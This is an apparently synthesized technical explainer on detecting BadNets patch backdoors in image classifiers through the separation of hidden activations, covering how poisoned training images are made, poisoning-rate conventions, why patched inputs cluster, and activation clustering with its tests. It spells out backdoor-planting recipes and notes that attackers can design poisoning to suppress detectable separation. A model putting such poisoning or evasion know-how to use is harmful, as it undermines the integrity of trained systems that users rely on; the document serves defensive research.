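# Detecting BadNets patch backdoors by the separation of hidden activations

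## Patch backdoors, the classifier's last layers and the detection task

A backdoor in an image classifier is a hidden rule that an attacker plants during training. The classifier still labels ordinary images correctly, but it gives an image with a certain mark, called the trigger, a label the attacker chose. The simplest trigger is a patch, a small fixed pattern of pixels ranging from one pixel to the size of a sticker. Patched images and ordinary images that receive the same label usually produce different patterns of activity inside the network. Activation clustering, spectral signatures and Mahalanobis distance are detection methods that use this difference.

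### The BadNets attack

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, planted patch backdoors in two classifiers. One classified handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They copied some of the training images, added one bright pixel or a small group of them to the bottom right corner of each copy, changed the copy's label, and trained the network on both sets. They tried all 90 pairings of a true digit with a false label. With the single-pixel patch, the error rate on clean digits was at most 0.17 percentage points higher than that of a network trained without the patched copies, and at most 0.09% of patched digits did not receive the false label.

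The other classifier sorted US traffic signs, and the patch was about the size of a Post-it note. With a yellow square as the patch, the network classified 90.3% of patched stop signs as speed-limit signs. Its average accuracy on clean signs was 89.3%, against 90.0% for the honestly trained network, so a customer who tested it only on clean images would have no reason to reject it. The network also classified a photograph of a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it stuck on it as a speed-limit sign, with 95% confidence.

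Gu and colleagues considered a customer who pays someone else to train the network or downloads a trained one. Their attacker therefore controls the data, the training settings and the final weights. Work on detection mostly assumes a weaker attacker. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018), the attacker knows the network's architecture and training algorithm and can tamper with the training data, but the victim does the training. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (Chen, Carvalho and colleagues, 2018) likewise assumes an attacker who can change only some of the images and labels. Anyone who collects training images from the web or from paid volunteers is exposed to this kind of attack.

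Tran and colleagues give an example of the attack at a realistic scale. CIFAR-10 is a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck. It has 50,000 training images, 5,000 per class, and 10,000 test images. The attacker takes 250 airplane images, turns one pixel near the bottom right of each grey, labels them "bird" and adds them to the training set. Airplane is the source class, bird is the target class, and the 250 added images are the poisoned examples. The victim trains on all 50,250 images without knowing about the grey pixel.

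The resulting network classifies clean test images about as accurately as an unpoisoned one. Tran and colleagues report eight combinations of patch, source and target in their main results. With 250 poisoned examples, clean accuracy was between 92.2% and 92.9%, compared with 92.67% for a network trained without poison. To test the backdoor, they stamped the patch on 1,000 test images of the source class. A patched image shown to the model after training is a triggered input, and the attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs that the model assigns to the target class. This rate ranged from 74.2% to 99.8% with 250 poisoned examples and from 89.8% to 99.9% with 500.

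The attack therefore takes little effort, but it does not always work. Tran and colleagues counted a backdoor as installed once its success rate reached about 90%. The grey pixel on airplanes fell short of that rate with 250 poisoned examples and reached it with 500. On a second architecture, VGG, 250 examples were often too few.

### From image to representation to label

A convolutional classifier is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by learned weights, adds a learned constant and applies a simple non-linear function. Gu and colleagues write this as aᵢ = φ(wᵢaᵢ₋₁ + bᵢ), where the entries of aᵢ are the activations of layer i. The early layers apply the same small filters at every position in the image, so they respond to local features such as edges and patches of colour. Later layers combine these into larger shapes.

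The stack divides naturally into two parts, as Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning*, describe it: a feature extractor, which turns an image into a list of features, and a classifier, which turns the features into a label. In the narrowest version of this division the classifier is just the final linear layer. Write h for the activations of the last hidden layer, also called the penultimate layer. The final layer computes one score for each class k,

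score(k) = wₖ · h + bₖ,

and a function known as softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The class with the highest score wins.

A layer's representation of an input is the vector of activations it produces for that input. In Gu and colleagues' MNIST network, the penultimate layer's representation consists of 512 numbers. The network reduces these to ten scores, which alone determine the label, so two images can have the same label but very different representations.

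If the penultimate layer had only two neurons, each image would be a point on a plane, and the 5,000 clean bird images would form a cloud of points. The mean μ is the average of their activation vectors and marks the centre of the cloud. The covariance Σ is the average of (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ over the images and describes the cloud's shape. For two neurons, Σ is a 2 × 2 matrix. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the two neurons, and its off-diagonal entries, which are always equal, show how far the neurons rise and fall together.

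If both variances are 5 and the shared entry is 4, the cloud is shaped like a cigar pointing up and to the right, with variance 9 along its length and 1 across it. The direction of greatest variance is called the principal direction, and it is the top eigenvector of Σ. The variance along any direction is uᵀΣu, where u is a vector of length one in that direction. How unusual a dot is depends on the cloud's shape as well as its centre. A dot four units from the centre is ordinary if it lies along the cigar, where the standard deviation is 3, but very unusual if it lies across it, where the standard deviation is 1.

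The 250 patched airplanes are dots on the same sheet, and they also carry the label "bird". They usually form a small cluster apart from the clean birds, because the patch alone is enough to predict their label. The distance between the two clusters is the latent separation. If the patched airplanes mix with the clean birds instead, they can't be detected from this layer. *Circumventing Backdoor Defenses That Are Based on Latent Separability* (2022) uses the term "latent separability assumption" for the expectation that the target class forms two clusters and every other class forms only one.

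### How much of the data is poisoned

The 250 images are a large or a tiny share of the data depending on the total used, and authors use at least four different totals. *BackdoorBench* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a large comparison of attacks and defences, gives the share of the whole dataset. Chen and colleagues give the share of images with the target label. Tran and colleagues write "5%" for 250 added images, dividing by the number of clean images in the target class.

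| The 250 poisoned images divided by | Total | Rate | Convention of |
|---|---|---|---|
| all images with the target label | 5,250 | 4.8% | Chen and colleagues |
| clean images with the target label | 5,000 | 5.0% | Tran and colleagues |
| all images in the dataset | 50,250 | 0.5% | Wu and colleagues |
| clean images in the dataset | 50,000 | 0.5% | Gu and colleagues |

For a detector that processes the data one label at a time, the relevant figure is the class poisoning rate ε in the top row. Dividing the number of poisoned images by the number of clean images with that label instead gives a rate r, where ε = r/(1 + r). The two rates are close when few images are poisoned, but the gap grows as poisoning increases. For example, r = 10% corresponds to ε = 9.1%, and r = 33% corresponds to ε = 24.8%.

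Confusing the poisoning rate of the label with that of the dataset is a far larger error. If a dataset has K classes of equal size and the attacker adds poisoned images amounting to a fraction q of it, all under one label, then the poisoned fraction of that label is ε = Kq/(1 + Kq). In CIFAR-10, a dataset rate of 5% means 2,500 poisoned images, which make up a third of the target label. At 10%, the highest rate that Wu and colleagues tested, the "bird" label contains as many patched images as real birds. The effect is stronger with more classes. Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes of 500 images each, so poison amounting to 5% of that dataset would fill 91% of the target label and make the clean images the outliers.

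### Filtering a dataset and flagging an input

Defenders face two different tasks, and a method that suits one may be useless for the other.

The first is to filter a training set that may contain poison. The defender trains a network on the set, computes the representation of every training image, and looks within each label for a group of images whose representations differ from the rest. The defender then deletes the suspect images and retrains from scratch. Activation clustering and spectral signatures both work this way, and neither needs data known to be clean.

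The second task is to flag triggered inputs to a finished model. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026) describe a typical version in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*. The defender receives the trained weights but knows nothing about the training process or the data. The defender also has a trusted set, a sample of inputs on which the model is known to behave normally. For each new input, the defender must judge whether the model is processing it in the same way as the trusted ones. Mahalanobis distance suits this task because it measures how far an input's representation lies from those of the trusted inputs, relative to their normal spread.

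In filtering, the poisoned examples distort the mean and covariance that the defender uses to look for them, although there are many to find at once. In flagging, the defender can compute clean statistics from the trusted set but may see only one triggered input at a time. Neither task requires the defender to decide whether a model has a backdoor without seeing the trigger, which is probably much harder.

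The most direct measures of a filter are the share of the poison it removes and the number of clean examples it discards. Accuracy is a poor substitute because, with ε at 4.8%, a filter that removes nothing still correctly classifies 95.2% of the examples with the target label. Chen and colleagues therefore also report the F1 score, which is high only if the filter finds most of the poison and most of what it flags is poison.

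The defender ultimately cares about the attack success rate after retraining. In the worst case among Tran and colleagues' main results, the filter removed 77% of the 250 poisoned images and left 57. Their rule deletes one and a half times the largest number of poisoned images that the defender expects. If that number is 250, the rule deletes 375 images, of which 182 would be clean images of the target class. Even so, the attack success rate fell from 74.2% to 2.0% after retraining, because the remaining 57 poisoned images were too few to plant the backdoor again.

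The baseline for that 2.0% is 1.2%, the share of patched images that a network trained only on clean data mistakenly put in the target class. For another combination, the rate after filtering was 8.3%, but the clean network's rate was 8.0%, so the 8.3% does not indicate that filtering partly failed.

Wu and colleagues combine the two things a defender wants, a large fall in attack success and no loss of clean accuracy, in a defence effectiveness rate:

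DER = (fall in attack success − fall in clean accuracy + 1) / 2,

where both falls are fractions and a rise counts as zero. A defence that changes nothing scores 0.5, not 0. The case with 57 missed images scores 0.86, close to the 0.87 that a perfect defence would have earned against such a weak backdoor. A DER is therefore hard to interpret without the attack success rate before the defence.

The usual measure for flagging is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen triggered input gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. The AUROC does not require a threshold, but it can make a detector look more useful than it is when triggered inputs are rare. For example, if ten of 10,000 inputs carry the patch, and a threshold catches nine of them while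 flagging 1% of the clean inputs, the defender would have to check about 100 false alarms to find the nine triggered inputs.

The AUROC also depends on whether the detector must score each input as it arrives or can first collect a batch of unlabelled inputs. EleutherAI's *mad research update* reports tests of both on language models trained to answer reliably or unreliably depending on a name in the prompt. The best detector's average AUROC was 0.87 when it scored inputs one at a time and 0.94 when it could use the batch.

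### Why patches serve as a test case

Flagging triggered inputs is also a standard exercise in mechanistic anomaly detection, the task of deciding whether a given output came from the model's normal internal processing. The idea comes from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* defines an anomaly as an input that the model handles in an unusual way, even if the input itself looks ordinary. An example is an unremarkable photograph of an airplane with one grey pixel, which the network labels "bird" through an abnormal process. Such judgements are generally hard to check because there is no accepted formal definition of an anomalous mechanism, as Erik Jenner and colleagues acknowledge in a post on empirical work in the field. With a patch backdoor, the experimenter knows the cause because they inserted it, and can compare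 the same image with and without the patch. However, this makes the task somewhat artificial. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) describes the wider goal as flagging departures from expected behaviour without assuming any specific trigger mechanism, whereas a detector built for patches can assume a good deal about the trigger. BadNets is also easy to defend against by current standards. Wu and colleagues tested 16 defences against 12 attacks and found that most of the defences removed BadNets easily.

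## Why patched inputs form their own cluster inside the target class

The final linear layer only partly explains why patched airplanes are separated from clean birds in latent space. For the layer to classify a patched airplane as a bird, the image's activations must differ from those of clean airplanes, but they could still lie in the middle of the clean bird activations.

### What the final layer requires

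Suppose the network gives a clean airplane the representation h and labels it correctly. With s for the source class and t for the target class, the airplane's margin over "bird" is

m = (wₛ − wₜ) · h + bₛ − bₜ,

which is positive. The patch changes h to h + δ, and the bird score overtakes the airplane score only if

(wₜ − wₛ) · δ > m.

The patch must therefore shift the representation along the direction wₜ − wₛ by more than the original margin and also raise the bird score above those of the other eight classes.

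Training usually makes the labelled class win by a clear margin. *Training set cleansing of backdoor poisoning by self-supervised representation learning* (2022) analyses a linear classifier that fits every training example with a margin of at least τ. For this classifier to label a patched airplane "bird" with that margin, the patch must cancel the airplane's own margin of at least τ and add at least τ for "bird", so it contributes at least 2τ. In such a model, the patch is therefore stronger evidence for "bird" than the rest of the picture is for "airplane".

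Researchers who know the trigger can measure this shift directly. *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers* (2026) averages the difference in activations at a given layer between paired images with and without the trigger. Editing the activations or the weights along the resulting direction lowered the attack success rate, so the backdoor depends on that direction.

That direction compares a patched airplane with the same airplane before patching. A detector that searches the examples labeled "bird" instead depends on the mean shift Δ, which is the mean representation of the poisoned examples minus that of the clean target-class examples. The inequality above puts no lower limit on the size of Δ.

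Suppose a hidden layer has two neurons, and the bird score minus the airplane score equals the activation of the first. Clean airplanes lie around (−3, 0) and clean birds around (3, 0). A patch that moves airplanes to (3, 0) mixes them with the birds, so Δ is zero. A patch that moves them to (3, 5) puts them five units away from the birds. Both patches produce the label "bird" with the same confidence, because the second neuron doesn't affect the difference between the scores.

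In the BadNets digit classifier, the output probabilities depend only on the nine independent differences between the ten class scores, so the 512-number hidden representation can vary in the other 503 directions without changing the output. The final layer therefore allows patched inputs to form a separate cluster inside the target class, but does not require them to.

### Three explanations and their predictions

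Tran and colleagues attribute the gap to amplification. The grey pixel predicts the label "bird" by itself, so a stronger response to it in later layers reduces the loss on all 250 patched images at once. Training therefore amplifies a signal that starts as one of 1,024 pixels.

On this account, the gap should appear in the learned representation but not in the pixels. Tran and colleagues plotted 5,000 clean and 500 poisoned examples along the direction of greatest variance. The two groups overlapped in the pixels and separated clearly in a late layer. Their detector failed on pixels even when they switched off the random flips and shifts of the training images, which move the patch around. Clustering raw pixels also largely failed for Chen and colleagues. In Tran and colleagues' late layer, the lengths of the two groups' vectors still overlapped substantially, and projecting the vectors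 onto a random direction did not separate the groups either. The patch therefore adds activity in a particular direction, which a detector has to find.

Chen and colleagues put more weight on the features that a patched input keeps from its source class. A patched airplane still looks like an airplane, and the network still has to tell airplanes from birds, so its representation of the patched airplane should keep some airplane features that clean birds lack. The network has no comparable reason to separate one kind of bird from another.

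In a test on MNIST, researchers merged the digits 7, 8 and 9 into a single class and poisoned it with patched 4s, 5s and 6s. In a three-dimensional projection of the last hidden layer, the poisoned examples grouped together near the clean 4s, 5s and 6s. The clean 7s, 8s and 9s were much less distinct from one another. Splitting the merged class into two clusters separated poisoned from clean examples with 99.9% accuracy, even though the poison came from three source classes.

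Another possibility is that the network learns a separate shortcut rule that labels any patched image "bird", whatever the object. *Demon in the Variant* (2019) supports this with an experiment on how many source classes an attacker needs. The researchers pasted the trigger on 200 images from each source class they used and gave those images the target label. Images from one source class were enough to plant a backdoor that also worked on other classes. A network that had learned "airplane plus patch means bird" would not mislabel a patched truck. The researchers conclude that the trigger acts as an "alternative channel" to the target label.

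The three accounts overlap, since amplification describes what training does to the patch signal and a shortcut describes the rule that results. They still lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | Poison from one source class | Poison from several source classes | Patch stamped on a clean target-class image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amplification | One cluster, displaced in the direction of the patch signal | The same displacement for every source class | The image moves too |
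| Retained source features | A cluster close to the source class | A group close to each source class | The image stays where it was |
| Shortcut rule | One cluster, joined by patched images from other classes | One compact cluster | The image joins the cluster |

The shortcut account also predicts a smaller gap when the backdoor works only for particular source classes, because the network must then use the object as well as the patch. *Demon in the Variant* found that patched images did resemble normal ones more closely in that case. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) describes test models with triggers that work on a single source class. These triggers helped verify that a model had learned the intended mapping from source to target rather than just recognising the patch.

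### Testing the explanations

If labels drive the amplification, removing them should remove the cluster. *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process* (2022) compares networks trained on poisoned data by supervised learning and by self-supervised learning, which learns from the images without using their labels. The poisoned examples formed their own cluster after supervised training, but lay close to clean images of their true class after self-supervised training.

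Patched images start out resembling the source class, and training on the false labels pulls them away from it. The evidence comes from t-SNE plots, which keep near neighbours together but do not preserve distances, so it shows that the images form groups but not how far apart the groups are.

The same paper includes a label-consistent attack, in which the poisoned images actually belong to the target class. These images also formed a separate cluster under supervised training. Features retained from a source class can't explain that cluster, because the attack has no source class. But such attacks usually alter the images in ways other than adding a patch, and those alterations may contribute to the separation.

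*Safety-Efficacy Trade Off* (Granziol, 2026) reports measured distances. Granziol trained a 110-layer residual network on CIFAR-10 with a small L-shaped trigger and a poison fraction of 1%. If that fraction refers to the whole training set, the class poisoning rate ε is about 9%. He then measured the representations just before the final layer for clean and patched images of every class.

Before patching, the mean activations of the nine non-target classes were 5.1 to 6.2 units from the mean of the clean target class. After patching, they were 1.1 to 1.8 units away. Within each class, activations also varied less for patched images than for clean ones. The patched images' activations had lost most of what distinguished their source classes and gathered in one small region, as the shortcut account predicts.

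Stamping the trigger on images from the target class moved their mean activation by 1.9 units and reduced the spread from 2.2 to 0.9. These images already had the right label and contained no features from another class, so the patch alone must have caused the shift.

It is harder to tell whether a detector could separate the patched images from the clean target images, because the spread of 2.2 combines the variation in many directions into one number. If that variation were equal in 64 directions, the standard deviation in each would be about 0.28, and a shift of 1.1 would be four standard deviations. If it all lay along the direction of the shift, 1.1 would be only half a standard deviation. Distinguishing these cases requires the covariance, which Granziol's averages do not include.

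Patched images lie near the target class in Granziol's experiments, but near their source classes in those of Chen and colleagues. The networks differ greatly in depth, and training may discard source features more readily when there are more layers, although neither paper tests this. Together, the experiments suggest that amplification and a shortcut rule create the cluster. Retained source features can widen the gap between patched images and clean images of the target class, and seem to do so more in some networks than in others.

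### A neuron that learns to detect the patch

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, analyse a model small enough to solve exactly. It has two classes, which can stand for airplanes and birds. Clean airplanes form a Gaussian cloud of inputs around the point μ, clean birds form one around −μ, and both clouds have the same covariance Σ. The attacker takes a fraction π of the airplanes, adds a trigger αv to each and labels them "bird". Here v is a direction of length one and α is the strength of the trigger. The training data then have three clusters:

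| Cluster | Share of the data | Centre | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean airplanes | (1 − π)/2 | μ | airplane |
| Clean birds | 1/2 | −μ | bird |
| Patched airplanes | π/2 | μ + αv | bird |

The class poisoning rate is ε = π/(1 + π), so π = 10% means ε = 9.1%. The mean shift, measured here on the inputs, is

Δ = (μ + αv) − (−μ) = 2μ + αv.

The 2μ term comes from the source class and the αv term comes from the patch, so the model includes both differences that a detector might pick up. We have yet to explain how training turns the patch into a feature.

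The classifier is a single quadratic neuron,

f(x) = w · x + (β/2)(u · x)² + c,

which answers "airplane" if f is positive and "bird" if it is negative. The linear part w · x can tell the two clean classes apart. The squared part measures the input along one direction u, and β determines how strongly it affects the answer. When the data contain no poison, training sets β to zero. The poison makes β negative, so an input with a large value of u · x moves towards "bird". The neuron has acquired a detector for the patch.

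For a small amount of poison, β is proportional to u · v, the overlap between the feature direction and the trigger. A direction with no overlap produces no detector, because the squared feature then has the same distribution in all three clusters. A random direction is nearly as useless when the input has many dimensions. Its overlap with the trigger is typically about 1/55 of the trigger's length in CIFAR-10's 3,072 input dimensions, after rescaling to equal variances. Learned features matter because training can turn u towards the trigger.

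Among directions with the same amount of ordinary variation, the one with the greatest overlap is

u* ∝ Σ⁻¹v,

which Seddik and Seddik call the whitened trigger. Whitening means rescaling the data so that clean examples vary equally in every direction. The cigar-shaped cloud from the previous section shows what Σ⁻¹ does. Treat its two coordinates as inputs, each with variance 5 and with a shared entry of 4, and let the trigger raise only the first input, so v = (1, 0). Then Σ⁻¹v is proportional to (5, −4).

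The best detector therefore subtracts 0.8 times the second input from the first. The two inputs normally rise and fall together, so the subtraction removes much of the first input's ordinary variation and makes the trigger easier to detect. A trigger of strength 1 moves the first input by 0.45 standard deviations and the combination by 0.75.

The model can also be worked through with numbers. Measure distances in whitened units, place each clean class 1.5 standard deviations from the midpoint between them, and let the trigger add a shift of 4 standard deviations at right angles to the line joining the classes. With π = 10% and u = u*, Seddik and Seddik's formulas give the following scores at the centres of the three clusters, rounded to two decimals:

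| Cluster centre | Linear part | Patch detector | Constant | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean airplanes | 0.66 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.69 |
| Clean birds | −0.66 | 0 | 0.02 | −0.64 |
| Patched airplanes | 0.42 | −0.96 | 0.02 | −0.52 |

Patched airplanes and clean birds get similar total scores for different reasons. The linear part still scores a patched airplane as an airplane, but the detector outweighs it. The centres of the two groups are 5 standard deviations apart in whitened units. The difference is easy to see when the two parts of the score are examined separately.

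This calculation assumes that the neuron uses exactly u*. Seddik and Seddik tested this by training every parameter, including u, with the same class separation and poison fraction. The learned direction reached 0.95 of the greatest possible overlap for a trigger shift of 4 standard deviations, and 0.64 for a shift of 16. Training thus finds a direction close to the whitened trigger when the trigger is moderate, but less close when it is very strong.

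The model is much simpler than a real classifier. It has one neuron and no hidden layers above it, so it can't show whether later layers keep or discard the source features. All the poisoned inputs come from a single class. The model adds the same vector every time, but a real patch overwrites pixels, so the change depends on what was there before. Squaring also makes the detector respond to the reverse of the trigger, unlike a typical neuron in a classifier. Seddik and Seddik leave general activation functions, finite training sets and trained feature directions to future work.

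Their image experiments do not fill these gaps. They estimated means and covariances from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, sampled artificial Gaussian data from them, and used the direction of greatest variation as the trigger. That trigger spreads across the whole image rather than covering a small patch. The model is good evidence that training can build a patch detector and that the detector depends on Σ⁻¹v, but it doesn't predict how large the gap will be in a deep network.

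### Measurements of individual neurons

Large networks seem to contain neurons that behave like this detector. In *UNIT*, Cheng, Shen and colleagues (2024) examined ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, one clean and the others with backdoors from BadNets and ten other attacks. They used Shap, which estimates how much each neuron contributes to an output, to select the 1% of neurons in the twelfth layer that mattered most for poisoned inputs. They then recorded these neurons' activations on 1,000 clean and 1,000 poisoned inputs.

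In the backdoored networks, poisoned inputs produced much larger activations than clean ones. When Cheng and colleagues stamped the BadNets patch on images for the clean network and selected neurons in the same way, the patched and unpatched inputs were indistinguishable. The large response to the patch therefore appears only after training on poisoned data, as amplification predicts.

The selection exaggerates how visible the effect would be to a defender. Cheng and colleagues chose the neurons using poisoned inputs, which a defender normally lacks, and the other 99% of the layer may respond much less distinctively. They also describe the comparison group only as clean samples. If it included all ten classes, part of the difference could be what normally separates the target class from the rest, although the size of the activations suggests that this doesn't explain all of it.

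The defence by Cheng and colleagues tests whether large activations help cause the false label or are only a side effect of the patch. It caps each neuron's activation at an upper limit chosen using a small set of clean images. They report that this effectively removes many kinds of backdoor while largely preserving accuracy on clean images. The large activations are therefore part of how the network reaches the false label.

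### When linear separability is evidence

Patched and clean images with such a gap between them can be called nearly linearly separable, meaning that a hyperplane (the higher-dimensional version of a line in the plane) has almost all the patched images on one side and almost all the clean images on the other. In a wide layer, this can be true of any two groups of images, even groups chosen at random.

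Thomas Cover proved the relevant counting theorem in 1965. Take N points in D dimensions with no special alignment between them, and consider every way of dividing them into two labelled groups. The share of these labellings that some hyperplane can produce equals the probability of getting at most D heads in N − 1 tosses of a fair coin:

share = 2^−(N−1) × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, D)],

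where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. For four points in a plane the share is 7/8. Of the 16 possible labellings, a line can produce 14, and the two exceptions put opposite corners together.

The 5,250 images labelled "bird" pass through a layer with 4,096 activations, from 64 filters at 64 positions each. For these numbers, the formula gives the chance of at most 4,096 heads in 5,249 tosses. The mean is about 2,625 heads and the standard deviation is 36, so 4,096 is about 40 standard deviations above the mean. A hyperplane can therefore produce all the labellings except a fraction smaller than one in 10³⁵⁰.

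Most of these labellings divide the points roughly in half, whereas the poisoned inputs make up only 250 of the 5,250. If the points are scattered independently and symmetrically around the origin, every labelling has the same chance of being separable, so the same odds apply to this uneven split. Real activations do not meet this condition exactly, but a researcher could still pick 250 clean birds at random, call them "patched" and expect to find a hyperplane that separates them perfectly from the rest.

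Separation is much better evidence of a real patch signal when the hyperplane is fitted to some of the patched and clean images and tested on others. A hyperplane fitted to arbitrary labels would do no better than chance on the held-out images, while one that follows a real patch signal would still separate them.

Separation in a few dimensions is also informative. A threshold on a single axis can produce only 2N labellings of N points. For the 5,500 examples that Tran and colleagues plotted, that is 11,000 of the 2⁵⁵⁰⁰ possible labellings. They also chose the axis without using the poison labels, so the clear division along it is strong evidence of a gap. The grouping that Chen and colleagues saw in three dimensions is strong evidence too.

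A real boundary may still be hard to find. A researcher who knows which images carry the patch can fit a hyperplane directly, but a defender has to discover the direction from unlabelled data. The cigar-shaped cloud from earlier has variance 9 along its length and 1 across it. Suppose a patched cluster of the same shape lies 4 units away across the cigar. With ε at 4.8%, the patched images raise the variance across the cigar from 1 to about 1.7, while the variance along its length stays at 9. A defender who looks only along the direction of greatest variance will therefore see the two clusters overlap, although they are four standard deviations apart across the cigar.

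### Neural collapse predicts a smaller gap

The separation may shrink late in training. *Trojan Cleansing with Neural Collapse* (Gu, Javidi and colleagues, 2024) describes neural collapse, a pattern that emerges when training continues after the network has fitted every training example. The penultimate-layer representations of each class converge towards their mean, and the class means become evenly spaced. Patched airplanes are labelled "bird", so complete collapse would bring them and the clean birds to the same point and reduce Δ to zero.

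Gu, Javidi and colleagues measured how far this process went in clean and backdoored networks. One of their measures compares variation within classes with variation between class means, and lower values indicate more collapse. They give the poisoning rate as a share of the whole dataset, so the table also includes approximate rates within the target class. For GTSRB, a set of German traffic signs in 43 classes, these rates assume a target class of average size.

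| Dataset | Share of dataset poisoned | Approximate ε | Within-class variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTSRB | 0% | 0% | 0.16 |
| GTSRB | 5% | 68% | 1.35 |
| GTSRB | 10% | 81% | 2.25 |
| GTSRB | 20% | 89% | 5.06 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0% | 0% | 0.89 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1% | 50% | 0.92 |
| CIFAR-100 | 5% | 83% | 0.88 |

Poisoning clearly weakened collapse on GTSRB. Gu, Javidi and colleagues also describe the effect on CIFAR-100 as significant, but their figures barely change and fall slightly at the higher poisoning rate. They found no significant difference in this measure on CIFAR-10. In most poisoned networks in the table, patched images also greatly outnumber the clean images of the target class, unlike in the example with 250 patched airplanes.

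The measure also does not isolate the gap that detectors use. It averages over all classes, so a split inside one of CIFAR-100's hundred classes could easily disappear. On GTSRB, the disturbance reached beyond the target class. Gu, Javidi and colleagues also counted how often the class mean nearest to a training image belonged to a different class from the one the network assigned. This never happened in the clean GTSRB network, but it happened for 16.8% of images at the highest poisoning rate. Their formula weights the 43 classes equally, so the target class could account for at most 2.3 percentage points of that figure.

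Another of their measurements fits the idea of a split target class more closely. On CIFAR-10, the target class's mean vector, measured from the average of all the class means, was consistently shorter than those of the other classes. Two groups that point in different directions would produce this result, because their average is shorter than either group's mean. The network's final-layer weights for the target class were also smaller, so other explanations are possible.

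Granziol uses neural collapse to argue that the representations of patched images become nearly identical to those of clean target images. In his measurements, patched images move most of the way toward the clean target images, but the means of the two groups remain at least 1.1 units apart. He also proves that some effective backdoors leave no visible spectral trace, but this proof is about the curvature of the loss with respect to the input pixels, so it does not imply that the hidden activations of patched and clean images coincide.

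Collapse is gradual, and in practice training may stop well before it is complete. Gu, Javidi and colleagues trained for 350 epochs, or passes through the data, although their networks had fitted the training set after about 120. Amplification can therefore create a gap that later training narrows but does not close. Neither paper tests this directly by tracking Δ and the spread of the clean target images throughout training.

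Whether patched inputs form their own cluster also depends on the attack and the layer. *FLARE* (2024) found visible clusters for some BadNets variants in shallow and middle layers, but these faded in deeper ones. Patched inputs tend to separate, but attackers can design poisoning to suppress the separation, so Keenan and colleagues treat a detectable pattern in the activations as an assumption of these detectors.

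## Activation clustering

If patched images form their own group under the target label, a defender can split the images under each label into two groups and check whether either group is poisoned. Chen and colleagues based activation clustering on this idea.

### From activations to two clusters

The method has six steps:

1. Train a network on the suspect dataset, poison included.
2. Run every training image through the network and keep the activations of the last hidden layer, which gave better detection on MNIST than using earlier layers as well.
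3. Group the activation vectors by label.
4. Reduce each vector to about ten numbers by independent component analysis.
5. Split the vectors under each label into two clusters with k-means.
6. Test whether either cluster is poison.

Independent component analysis (ICA) treats each vector as a mixture of signals that vary independently, and tries to recover those signals. For example, it can separate the voices in a room using recordings from several microphones. The usual algorithm first whitens the data, then rotates the axes until the distribution of values along each one is as unlike a bell curve as possible. The presence of a patch is plausibly such a signal, because most images under the label lack it and a minority have it.

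Chen and colleagues reduced the dimensionality of the activation vectors because distance is a poor way to tell near points from far ones in very high dimensions. They found independent component analysis (ICA) more effective than principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions of greatest variance. Six, ten and fourteen components worked about equally well.

K-means starts with two provisional centres. It assigns each point to the nearer centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. In this way it looks for clusters C₁ and C₂, with means μ₁ and μ₂, that minimise

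Σ_{a in C₁} ‖a − μ₁‖² + Σ_{a in C₂} ‖a − μ₂‖².

The earlier cigar-shaped cloud, with variance 9 along its length and 1 across it, shows why whitening matters. Suppose 15% of the images are patched and are shifted 4 units across the cigar. Cutting the cigar at the middle of its length lowers the average squared distance to a centre by 5.7, while splitting off the patched images lowers it by only 2.0. K-means therefore cuts the cigar and mixes patched with clean images. After whitening, the two reductions are 0.64 and 0.67, so k-means splits off the patched images, but only by a narrow margin. If far fewer images were patched, it would cut the cigar again.

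### Results on digits and traffic signs

In the main MNIST experiment, Chen and colleagues attacked all ten digits at once. They inverted a few pixels in the bottom right corner of some images of each digit and labelled them as the next digit up, with 9 becoming 0. Poisoned images made up 10% of the images with each label. The network had two convolutional and two fully connected layers.

Activation clustering classified 99.97% of the images correctly as poisoned or clean, with an F1 score of 99.96%. Results were nearly identical with 15% and 33% poison. Applying the same ICA and k-means steps to the raw pixels gave an F1 score of 15.8% and an accuracy of 58.6%, below the 90% that flagging nothing would have given. With 33% poison, the accuracy of pixel clustering rose to 90.8%, perhaps because the patched images then formed a large enough group to influence the split.

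The researchers cropped the traffic signs from LISA, a set of video frames recorded from a moving car, and sorted them into five classes. They repeated the BadNets attack on stop signs, using an image of a Post-it note as the patch. The method detected the poison perfectly at both 15% and 33%. The researchers could not plant a working backdoor with 10% poison or less, so the experiment does not test the method on small amounts.

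After finding the poisoned images, a defender can repair the model without retraining it from scratch. Chen and colleagues gave the poisoned MNIST images their true labels and continued training on those images alone. This took 14 epochs, compared with 80 for retraining, and cut the error rate on a mix of clean and patched digits from 31–36% to at most 1.6%.

### Three tests for poison

K-means returns two clusters even when every image is clean, so the defender still has to decide whether either cluster is poisoned. Chen and colleagues propose three tests for this.

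**Retraining.** The defender removes one cluster, trains a new network on the remaining data and uses it to classify the removed images. Let l be the number classified as their given label and p the number classified as the most common other label. The defender treats the cluster as poisoned if l/p is below a threshold, by default 1. For example, if the removed images are patched 9s labelled "0", the new network has not learned to associate the patch with "0" and usually classifies them as 9s. If the removed images are ordinary zeros, the zeros left in the training set are usually enough for the network to learn to classify them correctly.

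**Relative size.** Poisoned samples should form a small cluster, whereas clean classes tend to split more evenly. The defender sets a threshold at the largest share of a label's samples that an attacker could plausibly poison, and flags any cluster smaller than that.

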